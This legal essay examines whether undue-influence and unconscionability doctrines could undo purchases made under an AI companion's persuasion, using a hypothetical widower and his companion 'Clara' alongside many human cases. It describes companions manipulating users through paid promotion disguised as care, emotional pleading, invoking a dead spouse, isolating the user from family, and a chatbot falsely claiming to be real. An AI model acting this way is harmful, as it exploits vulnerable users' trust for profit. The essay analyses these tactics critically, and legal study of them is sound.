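In *The Limits of Artificial Companionship* (2026), Mauricio Figueroa, a legal scholar at Durham University, proposes banning undisclosed promotion in intimate exchanges and firmly separating commercial from non-commercial conversation. Figueroa builds on the philosopher Helen Nissenbaum's theory that each social setting has its own norms about who may use information and for what. For example, a patient tells a doctor things that would be out of place in a job interview. People talk to a companion to feel understood or comforted, and they interpret its concern in that light. If the companion delivers an advertisement in the same tone of concern, the operator is using the signals of a personal relationship to conduct a commercial one.

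On this account the harm goes beyond the purchase. Once Daniel learns that Clara's worry about his sleep was partly a sales pitch, he has reason to doubt her other expressions of worry, including those nobody paid for. Figueroa gives the example of a bereaved person who talks to a chatbot modelled on someone who has died and is nudged towards products that recall that person. Each sale may be small enough that no one complains, even if the total is large.

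Read narrowly, the ban would change little, because undisclosed paid promotion is usually deceptive already, though it would save regulators from proving in each case what users believed and whether the payment mattered to them. Figueroa's reasoning supports a stricter rule, because if the wrong lies in selling through a relationship of care, disclosing the payment doesn't remove it.

Figueroa's American precedents only partly support a stricter rule. One is the Restore Online Shoppers' Confidence Act of 2010, which deals with companies that sign customers up with a different seller just after an online purchase. He rightly sees a likeness, since those customers thought the selling was over. But the Act allowed such sales with clear disclosure and the customer's express consent, which makes it a better precedent for a strong label than for a ban. The other is the FTC's 1997 complaint over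 Joe Camel, a cartoon character that Figueroa sees as cigarette advertising disguised as children's entertainment. The FTC dropped the case in 1999, after a settlement between the tobacco companies and the states had banned cartoons in cigarette advertising, so it never produced a ruling on the principle.

A simpler objection is that friendship and selling already mix in ordinary life. Guests at a Tupperware party can handle this because they know why they were invited, and users of a paid companion likewise know they are customers. Figueroa's best answer is that someone who pays for a companion expects to be charged for its company, but doesn't expect it to be working for other sellers as well.

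A label can correct a false belief about who is paying, but it may not be enough to make the pitch less effective. In the bookshop experiment, labels had no statistically clear effect on what people chose. An operator might cite that result to argue that a fact which doesn't change buyers' choices isn't material. The experiment gives this argument limited support, because it didn't rule out a moderate effect and used cheap books of similar quality. A commission on a $25,000 annuity gives a buyer much more reason to get a second opinion.

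A companion can also present a disclosure as a sign of care. Clara might say, "I'll be honest with you, they earn a little if you buy it, but I'm only telling you because I hate to think of you lying awake." Daniel now knows about the commission, though a lawyer could argue over whether the second half of the sentence undermines the disclosure in the first. Daniel may well trust Clara more after hearing it.

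A total ban on paid recommendations in companion conversations would prevent this, but it would be open to challenge under the First Amendment. Under *Central Hudson* (1980), the government may restrict truthful advertising for a lawful product only if the restriction directly serves a substantial interest and goes no further than necessary. An operator would argue that requiring labels is an obvious way to restrict less speech. The government would then have to show that labels don't work for users who are attached to their companions, and nobody has tested this.

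A narrower rule might be easier to defend, since the instruction to persuade made the bookshop assistant so effective. A legislature could allow a companion to show a labelled product when the user asks for one, provided it appears outside the persona and alongside unpaid alternatives. The character would be forbidden to argue for it. Daniel could still find a sleep supplement through the app, but Clara could not promote it by telling him what his late wife would have wanted.

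## What courts require to find undue influence

A buyer can know exactly who profits from a sale and still agree to it because of another person's influence, so disclosing a commission does little to protect that buyer. In common-law countries, a court can undo the transaction for undue influence. The doctrine belongs to equity, the body of rules that English judges developed to correct injustices the older common law did not remedy. European consumer law gives the same phrase a separate statutory meaning.

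The leading modern account of undue influence is *Royal Bank of Scotland v. Etridge (No 2)* (2001), decided by the House of Lords, then Britain's highest court. Lord Nicholls, whose opinion all the other judges supported, explained that influence is undue when it would be unfair to treat the resulting consent as "the expression of a person's free will". He thought it impossible to be more precise, because people gain and use influence in too many different ways. Ordinary persuasion is lawful, even if it includes some exaggeration. He warned judges not to condemn a husband merely for being too hopeful about his business when he asked his wife to help finance it.

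### Two ways to prove it

A claimant can prove undue influence directly, with evidence of threats, bullying or relentless pressure. Lawyers call this actual undue influence. But someone who exploits another person's trust may not need to threaten them, and there may be no witnesses to what happened between them. Courts will therefore also infer undue influence from the parties' relationship and the nature of the transaction. Lawyers call this presumed undue influence.

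In *Bainbrigge v Browne* (1881), which Lord Nicholls used as an illustration, a father who was short of money got his children to pledge property due to them under their parents' marriage settlement as security for his mortgage debts. The judge had no direct evidence of pressure. But the children knew little about business and were still partly under their father's control, so he had to justify the transaction. He didn't come to court, and the children won.

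A claimant who wins has proved that undue influence happened, whichever way they proved it. Lord Clyde, another of the judges in *Etridge*, disliked the two labels because they make it sound as if there were two different wrongs. The two kinds of claim require different evidence. A claimant with direct proof doesn't have to show that the transaction looked suspicious or left them worse off, although people seldom sue over a transaction that benefited them.

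### How the presumption works

The claimant must first show a relationship in which one person trusted or depended on the other. In a few relationships, the claimant doesn't have to prove this because the courts presume influence, and the stronger party can't dispute it. Parents are presumed to have influence over their children, guardians over their wards, trustees over beneficiaries, solicitors over clients and doctors over patients. The High Court of Australia's list in *Thorne v Kennedy* (2017) also includes religious influence. The court presumes only that influence existed, so the claimant must still give it some reason to suspect that the influence was abused.

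Husbands and wives are not on the list, since large gifts between spouses are not strange. An English judge put engaged couples on it in 1848, but in *Thorne* the High Court of Australia refused to include them, because people now become engaged in varied circumstances.

Everyone else must prove that their own relationship was one of trust or dependence. A banker doesn't normally have this kind of influence over a customer, but may acquire it in exceptional cases. The stronger party need not dominate the weaker one. In *Goldsworthy v. Brickell* (1986), an elderly farmer had come to depend on his volunteer farm manager and granted him a tenancy on terms that were bad for the farmer. The Court of Appeal set the tenancy aside without proof of domination.

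The claimant must also show that the transaction calls for explanation. Under the classic test, a gift does so if it is "so large as not to be reasonably accounted for" by friendship, charity or other ordinary motives. Lord Nicholls defended this requirement in *Etridge* by arguing that, without it, courts would have to presume undue influence whenever children gave their parents Christmas presents or patients paid their doctors' normal fees. The presumption therefore arises when a patient gives her doctor her house, but not when she gives him a bottle of wine.

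Judges had come to call this requirement "manifest disadvantage", a label that caused difficulty when wives guaranteed their husbands' business loans. Such a guarantee is plainly bad for the wife in a narrow sense, because she takes on a serious debt and personally receives nothing, but she has good reasons to support the business if the family lives on it. Lord Nicholls dropped the label and returned to the older test of whether ordinary motives explain the transaction. Under that test, a wife's guarantee doesn't usually need further explanation, though a particular one might.

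Once the claimant has shown both trust and a suspicious transaction, the other side must produce evidence that the claimant acted freely. The worse the transaction was for the claimant, the better the explanation has to be. This is a rule about evidence, so the claimant still bears the overall burden of proof, and the judge weighs all the evidence together at the end of the trial.

The usual defence to a claim of undue influence is that the claimant took independent advice. The adviser doesn't have to approve of the transaction, because competent adults may make unwise decisions. It is often enough that someone with no stake in the transaction clearly explained its consequences. But a person can understand what they are signing and still be unable to refuse, so the judge has to decide, as a question of fact, whether the advice freed the claimant from the other person's influence.

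### *Allcard v Skinner* and the bars to rescission

In 1871 a wealthy merchant's daughter, Miss Allcard, entered an Anglican sisterhood devoted to charity and gave the sisterhood almost everything she owned. She vowed poverty and obedience, and the rules forbade her to seek advice from outsiders without permission from the superior, Miss Skinner. She left in 1879 and later sued to recover what the sisterhood had not yet spent of her money.

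When Miss Allcard lost before the first judge in 1887, *The Spectator* reported that she was unusually intelligent and had taken good advice, though not from a lawyer. In *Allcard v. Skinner*, decided that July, the Court of Appeal accepted that nobody had tricked her but still held that the presumption of undue influence applied. She had given her fortune to a woman she had vowed to obey, at a time when she couldn't freely consult anyone else, and Miss Skinner couldn't show that the gifts were independent of that influence.

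Miss Allcard still lost, because she had waited too long to claim. A transaction made under undue influence is voidable, which means that it stands until the victim chooses to undo it, and the victim can lose the right to do so. Two of the three judges held that Miss Allcard had lost that right by waiting about six years after she left, despite having access to lawyers throughout. According to *The Spectator*, she delayed because her first Catholic director had talked her out of claiming. Lord Justice Cotton dissented and would have let her recover what remained.

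Delay counts against a claimant mainly after the influence has ended, since a court can't reasonably expect someone to complain while still under it. Other bars to rescission depend on what has happened since the transaction:

- The claimant has affirmed it, for example by continuing to accept its benefits after learning of the right to undo it.
- An innocent third party has paid for the property.
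- The parties can no longer give back, even approximately, what they received.

The manager in *Goldsworthy* argued that the farmer had affirmed the tenancy, but the court disagreed.

Judges can also attach conditions when they undo a transaction. *Bridgewater v Leahy* (1998), a High Court of Australia case on a related doctrine, concerned an elderly farmer who had sold land to his nephew and forgiven most of the price. The court set aside the forgiveness on the condition that the nephew receive an allowance, to do "practical justice" between the parties.

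### When a third party applies the influence

In seven of the eight appeals that the House of Lords decided in *Etridge*, a wife had offered her share of the family home to a lender as security for her husband's debts or those of his company. She then claimed that he had obtained her signature by undue influence. The lender wanted to take possession of the home, though it had not pressured her itself.

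The judges wanted to protect these wives without making banks afraid to lend to small businesses. They held that a bank is "put on inquiry" whenever someone guarantees another person's debts and their relationship is not commercial. The bank must then make sure the guarantor understands the risk, normally by getting written confirmation from a solicitor who acts for her, but it doesn't have to investigate the marriage. The solicitor must meet her without her husband, explain in plain language that she could lose the house, and tell her the decision is hers alone. If the bank skips these steps, a court will treat it as if it had known about any undue influence by the husband.

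Lord Nicholls admitted that this procedure would not stop every husband from bullying his wife into signing. Four of the seven wives won their appeals, though three of them won only a full trial, and Mrs Etridge lost. The rules are still developing. In June 2025, in *Waller-Edwards v One Savings Bank*, the UK Supreme Court extended the bank's duty to joint loans in which more than a trivial part of the money pays one borrower's own debts. *Undue Influence* (Hill, 2025), a barrister's guide, covers the rules up to that decision.

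American courts often start from section 177 of the Restatement (Second) of Contracts, a summary of the law by the judges, scholars and practising lawyers of the American Law Institute. Courts can adopt it, as Maine's highest court did in the case summarised in LexPlug's *Russo v. Miller*, but it is not a statute. Section 177 defines undue influence as unfair persuasion of a victim who is either under the persuader's domination or justified by their relationship in assuming that the persuader will not act against the victim's welfare. A client who does not fear their lawyer could therefore still meet the second condition.

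The persuasion must also be unfair, whichever route the claimant takes. Courts decide this on the facts of each case. RVCC's textbook chapter *Real Assent* lists an unfair bargain and a lack of independent advice among the factors courts consider.

Section 177 also covers influence by someone outside the contract. The victim can undo the contract unless the other party acted in good faith, had no reason to know of the influence, and either gave something of value or relied materially on the deal. Open Casebook's *Defenses Against Contractual Liability* reproduces section 175, which has the same rule for duress. The American rule depends on what the other party had reason to know, whereas an English bank must act as soon as it knows that the guarantor and the debtor have a non-commercial relationship.

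In *Russo*, a woman with a history of psychiatric illness sold land for a grossly inadequate price and had no independent advice. The people who persuaded her were secretly acting for the buyers, so the buyers could not credibly claim to be innocent outsiders. The court allowed her to undo the sale.

### Overpersuasion in *Odorizzi*

Donald Odorizzi taught at an elementary school in California. In June 1964 the police arrested him on charges of homosexual activity, then a crime there. According to his complaint, he had just been questioned and released on bail, and had not slept for 40 hours, when the district superintendent and his school's principal came to his apartment. They said they wanted to help him, and that they would keep the matter quiet if he resigned at once but would otherwise dismiss him and publicise the arrest. He signed the day after his arrest. A month later the criminal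 case collapsed, and the district refused to take him back.

In *Odorizzi v. Bloomfield School District* (1966), the California Court of Appeal held that a teacher trying to undo his resignation could sue for undue influence, which it described as persuasion that "overcomes the will without convincing the judgment". Undue influence combines one person's unusual susceptibility with another's excessive pressure, and a great deal of one can make up for a shortage of the other. The court ruled out duress because the school officials had threatened only what the law entitled them to do. It also found that the teacher had not shown a relationship of trust, since an employee discussing the end of his job should expect each side to look after itself.

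The court listed seven signs of such overpersuasion and illustrated them with earlier cases. A widow had signed away her interest in her husband's estate within days of his funeral, an injured woman had settled a claim while in a plaster cast, and a landowner had agreed to pay a broker who woke her in the night.

| Sign of overpersuasion | Example from the judgment |
|---|---|
| An unusual or inappropriate time | The broker arrived at 1 a.m. |
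| An unusual place | The injured woman signed in hospital |
| A demand to finish at once | The officials told Odorizzi to resign immediately |
| Extreme emphasis on the consequences of delay | The broker said that the whole sale would fall through |
| Several persuaders against one person | Four of her husband's relatives approached the widow |
| No adviser for the weaker side | Odorizzi faced the two officials without a lawyer |
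| Claims that there is no time to get advice | The officials said he couldn't wait to consult a lawyer |

A claimant doesn't need all seven, but a court may find the pressure excessive if several occur together. The judges also said the district could have acted properly by calling Odorizzi to the office during working hours a day or two later, explaining his options and letting him consult a lawyer overnight.

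The court in Odorizzi made clear that regretting a purchase is not enough to undo it. A shopper can't return a dress because the saleswoman used all her wiles, and a man who buys desert land after hearing glowing forecasts can't undo the sale when no city is built there. The case reached the court before any trial, so the judges decided only that Odorizzi's account of the officials' conduct, if true, would be enough to establish undue influence.

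### California's four factors

California has since enacted a broader definition, partly to deal with the financial abuse of older people. From 2014, undue influence has meant "excessive persuasion" that overcomes a person's free will and "results in inequity". FindLaw's *California Code, Welfare and Institutions Code* sets out four factors that a court must consider:

- **The victim's vulnerability.** This can come from age, illness, isolation, emotional distress or dependency. The court may also consider whether the influencer knew about it or should have known.
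- **The influencer's apparent authority.** Relatives, carers, doctors, lawyers and spiritual advisers are among the examples, along with people who seem to be experts.
- **The influencer's tactics.** These include controlling the victim's information, contacts or sleep, and using haste, secrecy, intimidation or affection.
- **The fairness of the result.** A court may compare what the victim gave with what they received, or with what they had previously intended to do.

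Quinn and Heisler (2019), in *Undue Influence*, a set of training materials, explain that none of the four factors outweighs the others and that a judge can find undue influence even if not all four are present. The result must still be inequitable, because the definition requires inequity, but the statute expressly states that an inequitable result is not enough by itself. California's inequity requirement differs from English law, under which a claimant who can prove actual undue influence doesn't have to show any loss.

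A separate section makes it financial abuse to take property from an "elder" (a California resident aged 65 or over) by undue influence as defined here, or to help someone else do so. A victim who proves financial abuse can recover damages and legal fees, which may be more useful than rescission if the property is gone. *Establishing a Conservatorship Based Upon Undue Influence*, a guide for lawyers, points out that the 2014 definition did not replace the older ones, so a claimant can rely on several at once.

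### The solicitor who gave away a house

Louis Diprose, an Australian solicitor, fell in love with Mary Louth after they met in 1981. According to Case Judgments' *Louth v Diprose*, she treated him only as a friend. He gave her presents and paid her bills and her children's school fees. She later told him that she was about to lose the house she lived in and would kill herself if she had to leave. He bought the house and put it in her name. When they fell out some years later, he asked for it back and she refused.

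The trial judge found that Louth, knowing how Diprose felt about her, had falsely created an "atmosphere of crisis" about the house. In 1992 the High Court of Australia upheld the order that gave him the house, by six votes to one. The court undid the gift because Louth had exploited his emotional dependence. It would not have done so merely because a large gift to someone who didn't love him was unwise.

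Diprose won under the doctrine of unconscionable conduct. For it to apply, one person must have a special disadvantage that seriously affects their ability to judge their own best interests, and another must take unfair advantage of it. Generally, the stronger party must have known about the disadvantage or had reason to know. The trial judge thought undue influence would also have succeeded, but in the High Court Diprose relied only on unconscionable conduct.

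The result is more debatable than the outline suggests. Australian Contract Law's *Louth v Diprose* records that Justice Toohey dissented. He thought that Diprose, despite his infatuation, had understood what he was doing and its consequences. Diprose was also a lawyer, so he knew what it meant to put a house in someone else's name. The majority answered that knowing the consequences of a gift doesn't protect a person whose judgement about whether to make it has gone badly wrong.

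### What *Thorne v Kennedy* adds

In *Thorne v Kennedy*, the judges considered both doctrines on the same facts. Ms Thorne, a 36-year-old Eastern European woman with no substantial assets, met Mr Kennedy online. He was a 67-year-old property developer worth at least $18 million. (The names are pseudonyms.) She moved to Australia to marry him and depended on him for her home and her right to stay in the country.

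Eleven days before their wedding, Ms Thorne's fiancé told her that it would not happen unless she signed an agreement about money. Her family had flown in, and her dress was ready. Under the agreement, she would get nothing if the couple separated within three years, and only $50,000 if they separated later. An independent solicitor told her that the terms were entirely inappropriate and she shouldn't sign. Ms Thorne understood the solicitor to mean that it was the worst such agreement the solicitor had ever seen. She signed it four days before the wedding, and signed a nearly identical one after the wedding, again against advice. The couple separated in 2011.

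All seven judges set the agreements aside. Five relied on both undue influence and unconscionable conduct. For undue influence, they considered whether Ms Thorne could assess her alternatives and choose between them, and accepted the trial judge's finding that she had felt powerless to do anything but sign. It was enough that she had substantially subordinated her will to Mr Kennedy's, even if she was not an automaton. For unconscionable conduct, they looked at her position and at how he had used it. He had helped to create the urgency, and he knew how little choice she had.

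Justice Gordon agreed with the result but would have relied only on unconscionable conduct. In her view, Ms Thorne could still decide independently, but did so from a position of serious disadvantage that Mr Kennedy exploited. A person who decides independently can't claim undue influence, but can still claim unconscionable conduct if someone unfairly exploited the predicament in which they made the decision.

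The case also limits how far a stronger party can protect itself by sending the other person to a lawyer. Ms Thorne received excellent advice, in writing and in person, and twice signed against it. The majority treated this as evidence in her favour, because signing an agreement after hearing how bad it is is hard to explain by ordinary motives.

### Impaired consent or exploitation

Judges and scholars have never agreed on why undue influence justifies undoing a transaction. On one view, it does so because the weaker party did not properly consent. A court should then focus on the claimant's state of mind, including how dependent they were and whether advice restored their independence. The legal scholars Peter Birks and Chin Nyuk Yin took this approach, and the High Court of Australia borrowed their phrase "markedly sub-standard" to describe how impaired the claimant's judgement must be.

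On the other view, the stronger party has behaved badly by exploiting the relationship, so a court should examine what that person knew, whose interests they put first and whether they were candid. The language of *Etridge* mostly supports this view. Lord Nicholls wrote that undue influence means that "influence has been misused", and described the typical wrongdoer as someone who puts their own interests ahead of those of a person who trusts them.

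It usually makes no difference whether undue influence rests on the recipient's exploitation of the relationship or on the giver's impaired judgement, because both are present. The choice matters when the recipient is honest. In *Hammond v Osborn* (2002), an elderly man had given nearly £300,000, more than nine tenths of his liquid assets, to a neighbour who helped to look after him. The English Court of Appeal set the gift aside and said it would have done so even if her conduct had been beyond reproach. It quoted Lord Justice Cotton's explanation in *Allcard v Skinner* that the court intervenes as a matter of public policy, without finding "any wrongful act".

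That is hard to reconcile with a doctrine about misconduct. One could argue that a trusted person who accepts such a gift without making sure the giver has advice has taken unfair advantage, however kindly they meant it, but this comes close to calling every unrebutted presumption a wrong. Impaired consent explains *Hammond* more easily, though it has difficulty with people like Miss Allcard, who knew her own mind and gave away her money for a cause she believed in.

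Courts have not settled on one theory. Bigwood, in *Ill-Gotten Contracts in New Zealand*, finds that judges there drew on sources that don't fully agree. A claimant is therefore wise to bring evidence on both points, and a defendant who can prove only good intentions may still have to return the money.

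## Whether undue influence can apply to an AI companion

The persuader in every leading undue influence case was a human, such as a father, a mother superior or a fiancé. Paterson and Bant (2026) point out in *The undue influence of AI assistants, agents and companions* that courts generally apply the doctrine between humans, while an AI pursues purposes set by humans without understanding them. Even so, the existing rules can be applied fairly easily to Daniel's three purchases. He would probably fail to undo the annual plan or the supplement. Whether he could undo the annuity would depend at least as much on the rest of his savings as on Clara being software.

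### No case so far

No court appears to have ruled on a claim to undo a purchase made through an AI companion or chatbot because of undue influence or unconscionability, and no known court filing makes such a claim. Some claims may not be public, since small consumer disputes often go to arbitration.

Utah's suit against Snap, the company behind Snapchat, comes closest to an undue influence claim over an AI companion. The Utah Division of Consumer Protection's *Complaint and Jury Demand* (2025) relies partly on the state's Consumer Sales Practices Act, and the Utah Department of Commerce (2025) accuses Snap of profiting from "unconscionable design features" that addict children. According to the Standard-Examiner's *Utah sues Snapchat claiming its features keep kids addicted*, the state also alleges that Snap breached the act by launching its chatbot, My AI. But Utah is challenging a business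 practice and isn't asking a court to undo anyone's purchase.

Among private claimants, Allan Brooks's case most resembles Daniel's. Brooks is an adult who subscribed to ChatGPT Plus. His complaint, published by the advocacy group Tech Justice Law Project (2025), alleges addictive, sycophantic design and financial harm. Most private suits against AI developers plead negligence and product liability, according to *When AI causes harm*, by the plaintiffs' lawyers Yahoudai and Washington-Rothbaum (2026). Those claims make sense for a family that has suffered a death or a breakdown because they can bring damages, whereas rescission would return a subscription fee. Settlements also keep questions from reaching judges. For example, Google and Character.AI settled a Florida mother's suit over her son's suicide, as Browning (2026) notes in *Stealing Hearts, and Data*.

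### Trust in Clara and trust in the operator

Courts presume influence in certain relationships, but not between an AI companion and its user, so Daniel would have to prove that he trusted or depended on someone. His eight months of nightly confidences would help. But Clara is not a legal person, so she can't own his money and he can't sue her. He has to claim that he trusted the operator through her.

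The operator would reply that Daniel doesn't trust the company. He may complain about its prices and barely know its name. But a law firm's client can resent the billing department and still depend on the solicitor, and the client's dislike of the firm doesn't entitle the firm to keep a gift that the solicitor obtained for it. The operator has more control over Clara than any firm has over its solicitors, since it can change her character overnight.

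It would be harder for Daniel to show that he trusted Clara about money. In *Etridge*, Lord Nicholls described the typical claimant as someone who trusted another person with the management of their financial affairs. Comforting Daniel at night wouldn't by itself give Clara that role. If he had asked her about his bills and pension for months and usually done what she suggested, he would have good evidence of that kind of trust. If they had talked only about his late wife and his garden until the annuity came up, a judge might find that he was very fond of Clara but relied little on her judgement about money.

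### Marketing that promises care

American courts that follow section 177 of the Restatement can also consider whether the relationship justified Daniel in assuming that the other side would not act against his welfare. The companion's advertising and design are important evidence, because an operator that used them to encourage trust can't easily argue that his trust was unjustified. A complaint to the FTC about Replika, summarised by the Tech Justice Law Project, says that its advertisements promised therapeutic and emotional benefits and made unsupported claims about financial coaching. Kentucky alleges that Character.AI's chatbots were "intentionally modeled to simulate friendship, empathy, and trust", according to Bloomberg Government's *Kentucky Lawsuit Offers Blueprint for States to Sue AI Chatbots*.

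A slogan such as "always on your side" may be too vague to justify much by itself. Marks argues in *AI Fiduciaries and the Law* that courts should examine the marketing together with the system's design, how it presents itself in conversation and how users rely on it. The conversation could matter most. If Clara told Daniel that she would never steer him wrong about money, she gave him a more specific assurance than any advertisement, and he received it privately from a character he already trusted.

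The marketing supports Daniel's claim over the annual plan less than his claim over the annuity. However caring the advertisements were, he knew that the company sold the plan and wanted him to renew, whereas he had no such warning about the annuity.

The operator would also stress that Daniel knows Clara is software, but that knowledge doesn't defeat a claim, because undue influence doesn't require a mistake about who the other party is. Miss Allcard knew who Miss Skinner was. Most users know that their companion is software, and *Regulating Artificial Intimacy* (Fraser, Szczuka and Ciriello, 2026) cites research showing that people can be fully aware that a chatbot is artificial and still respond to it intensely. Some deliberately let themselves treat it as human because the experience is richer. Daniel can also believe that nobody is there when he talks to Clara and still believe that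 the company built her to look after him.

Some users don't know even that much. Browning recounts the death of Thongbue Wongbandue, a 76-year-old retired chef with cognitive problems after a stroke. A Meta chatbot called Big sis Billie repeatedly told him that she was real and gave him an address in New York. He fell on his way to the train and died three days later. He hadn't bought anything, but a user in his condition who had made a purchase could prove vulnerability much more easily than Daniel could.

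### Which purchases call for explanation

A $120 plan hardly calls for explanation, since Daniel has used the service nearly every night and many people pay more than that each year for television they seldom watch. Without the presumption, he would need to prove actual undue influence from what Clara said. One sad message would probably count as ordinary persuasion. A companion that kept him up for two hours, said it would die if he left and told him that his wife would be ashamed of him might well have exerted undue influence. To prove actual undue influence in England, he wouldn't have to show that the plan was bad value.

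In California, Daniel is also old enough to claim elder financial abuse. Clara's affection would count as a tactic, and a court could consider that he had meant to cancel. But a year of a service he enjoys, at the advertised price, is unlikely to be an inequitable result.

The supplement costs $720 a year, six times as much as the plan, but people often try a remedy that a friend recommends. If he bought many such products, the total could change a court's view. Figueroa mentions a reported case of $10,000 spent on in-app purchases for a virtual girlfriend. That sum might look suspicious even though no single purchase of clothes or coins would. Miss Allcard also gave away her fortune in stages.

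The annuity is the best candidate, although its size alone isn't decisive. Daniel exchanged the $25,000 for a series of payments rather than giving it away, and plenty of people his age buy annuities for good reasons. If he has $400,000 in savings and the annuity pays a competitive rate, ordinary motives explain the purchase. It is much harder to explain that way if the $25,000 was nearly all the money he could reach, if he would pay a heavy charge to withdraw it early, or if he had been saving it for a new roof.

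### What would rebut the presumption

If Daniel proved both trust and a suspicious purchase, the operator or the insurer would need evidence that he had decided freely. Neither an explanation from Clara nor a call with the insurer's salesperson could count as independent advice. Advice from someone with no stake in the sale would help, provided it freed Daniel to refuse. Like the bride in *Thorne v Kennedy*, he might ignore excellent advice, in his case because he thought refusing would hurt Clara.

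A pause might work better than advice. The operator could wait several days before completing any large purchase and prevent Clara from mentioning it in the meantime. These are some of the facts that might decide each claim:

| Purchase | Helpful to the seller's side | Helpful to Daniel |
|---|---|---|
| Annual plan | He compared the monthly and annual prices and paid two days later | He paid within minutes, after Clara had pleaded with him several times |
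| Supplement | He had already discussed it with his doctor | Clara told him that doctors don't understand grief |
| Annuity | He was asking about annuities before Clara mentioned one, and saw an adviser with no stake in the sale | Clara said his daughter would only worry, and he signed that night |

Chat logs could prove most of these facts. In many cases between humans, the judge has only two people's memories of a private conversation, and one or both of them may have died. After Wongbandue died, his family could read exactly what the chatbot had told him. But a log also preserves any evidence that helps the operator, such as Daniel's joke in March that Clara was after his money. It can't show what Daniel felt when he read a message, and the operator controls the full record, including the hidden instructions he never saw.

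Delay would probably harm Daniel's claim less than it harmed Miss Allcard's, because he still talks to Clara every night and may still be under her influence. His claim would be weaker if he had kept accepting the annuity payments after he was free of her influence and knew about the commission and his right to undo the purchase.

### A persuader without intentions

The Court of Appeal in *Hammond v Osborn* did not require an intention to take advantage for undue influence, and on the view that the doctrine protects people whose consent was impaired, the persuader's state of mind matters little. If such an intention were always required, Daniel's claim might fail, because a language model may have no intentions that a court would recognise.

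Other judges treat undue influence as exploitation, which is harder to apply to an AI companion because exploitation suggests intent. *The Phantom Agent* (Gervais and Nay, 2026) argues that courts have never needed to know what someone was actually thinking to find legal intent. In *Lucy v. Zehmer* (1954), a man who said he had been joking when he agreed to sell his farm had to sell it, because his words and conduct had reasonably conveyed a serious offer. Courts also attribute intent to corporations, which don't have minds. The paper cites the legal scholars Ian Ayres and Jack Balkin, who describe AI programs as risky agents without intentions. They suggest that the law can either ascribe an intention to such agents or apply an objective standard such as reasonableness.

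An objective standard suits the American rule, because a judge can decide whether persuasion was unfair by reading the companion's messages. Bant has also developed a theory of "systems intentionality", which holds that a company reveals its purposes through the systems it adopts and keeps running. Under that theory, an operator that saw a model's pleading increase renewals and kept the model would have trouble denying that it meant to profit from the pleading.

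Knowledge, which matters for unconscionable conduct, is harder to establish than intention. Clara's memory store may record that Daniel is a lonely widower, though no employee has read the entry. The operator would argue that nobody knew. Daniel's best reply is that the operator built the store to collect such facts and used them every night to make Clara a more persuasive companion, so it had every reason to know what kind of customer it was selling to.

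### Whose words they are

An operator might also argue that the model produced the words and nobody at the company approved them. Air Canada made a similar argument after its website chatbot gave a customer wrong information about bereavement fares. In 2024 a Canadian tribunal rejected the suggestion that the chatbot was a separate legal entity responsible for its own actions, and held the airline liable.

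Gervais and Nay reach the same result through existing American law. Statutes on electronic commerce recognise contracts made by "electronic agents", even when no human reviews them, and the company's decision to deploy the system supplies the necessary intent. A human agent can likewise bind an employer to acts that the employer neither foresaw nor wanted. Under the American Law Institute's restatement of agency law, however, a computer program can't be an agent and is an instrument of whoever uses it. That helps Daniel, because a company can't easily deny responsibility for what it did with its own instrument.

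Attribution is less clear when several people have shaped the character. On some apps another user wrote the persona, and the operator may rent the model from a different company. Teo, Porsdam Mann and Jurcys (2027) note in *The Ethical and Legal Complexities of Regulating Companion AI Chatbots* that human-like qualities can arise without deliberate design and may not be fully controllable. They find that neither American nor European law makes clear enough who is responsible for harm. In a dispute over a purchase, the natural defendant is the company that ran the conversation and took the money. The result might differ if Daniel had asked Clara to play a jealous girlfriend who begs him not to leave. The words would still come from the operator's product, but they would be harder to call unfair.

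### Influence for another seller

The operator itself sells the annual plan, but Daniel's annuity contract is with the insurer. The insurer would say that it dealt with him honestly and had never heard of Clara. Under section 177, that defense fails if the insurer had reason to know of the influence.

Much would depend on the insurer's arrangement with the operator. If the operator was selling as the insurer's agent, the insurer could hardly claim to be an outsider, just as the buyers in *Russo v. Miller* couldn't. Even without an agency, an insurer that pays a companion app for customers has some reason to ask how the app finds them. A supplement maker that pays thousands of websites through an affiliate network has a better excuse for not asking, since it may never have learned that one of them offered an AI companion.

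The procedure in *Etridge* for protecting guarantors is hard to apply to Daniel because he isn't guaranteeing anyone's debts, but the reasoning behind it is still useful. The House of Lords placed a modest burden on banks because the banks could foresee a risk in a particular kind of deal and reduce it at little expense. A court could apply the same reasoning to an insurer that accepts a lonely customer's savings through an AI companion, though this would be a new rule.

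In California, Daniel might be able to claim against the operator over the annuity even though the insurer received the money, because the elder-abuse statute also covers those who help.

### Terms of service and arbitration

The operator's terms probably say that Clara is for entertainment, she doesn't give financial advice and the company owes users no special duty. These terms make it somewhat harder for Daniel to argue that his trust was justified. But they don't prove that he bought freely eight months later, and a court would look at what happened after he clicked "accept". Marks argues that companies shouldn't be able to cultivate the kind of trust people place in an adviser and then use boilerplate to disclaim an adviser's responsibility.

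Arbitration is a more practical obstacle. Under *Prima Paint* (1967), a US Supreme Court case about fraud, someone who challenges a whole contract containing an arbitration clause must usually do so before the arbitrator. To stay in court, Daniel would have to show that the clause itself was invalid. Arbitrators can apply undue influence, but their decisions are usually private and don't bind later courts, so even a run of successful claims might not change the law. Since 2011, companies have also been able to use these clauses to prevent most consumers from bringing class actions.

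A mother whose autistic son used Character.AI testified to the Senate Judiciary Committee (2025) about the harm he had suffered. Briefly's *After child's trauma, chatbot maker allegedly forced mom to arbitration* reports that the company allegedly pushed her into arbitration for a $100 payout. The arbitration clause in Clara's terms might not cover Daniel's dispute with the insurer, because the annuity is a separate contract with its own terms.

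### Small sums and many users

Rescission gives Daniel his money back, less an allowance for what he has used, but it does little to discourage the operator. In the imagined experiment on Clara's pleading, the operator gained 300 extra renewals worth $36,000. If ten of those 300 users sued and won, the operator would refund at most $1,200. If all 300 won, it would lose only what it had gained, plus its legal costs.

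The experiment also can't show which 300 people renewed only because of the pleading. About 800 of the 1,100 who renewed would have done so without it, so on these figures alone there is only about a 27% chance that it caused Daniel to renew. A court deciding his claim would want evidence about him, but a regulator challenging the practice could rely on the totals.

The calculation might change in California, where a successful elder-abuse claimant can recover legal fees. An operator that had to pay those fees over every $120 annual plan would soon reconsider the companion's pleading. But Daniel would find inequity hardest to prove for that plan.

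### Vulnerability that a product creates

DiPaola and Calo, in *Socio-Digital Vulnerability*, object that the law usually treats vulnerability as a fixed status, such as being a child. They imagine an ordinary adult man who starts drinking after a trauma and becomes attached to a Replika character. He belongs to no protected group, so no special safeguards apply. They use "socio-digital vulnerability" to mean people's susceptibility, in digital environments, to interference with their decisions, social lives or sense of who they are. A company can create this susceptibility as well as exploit it. Teo and colleagues similarly describe "emergent vulnerabilities" that develop through use.

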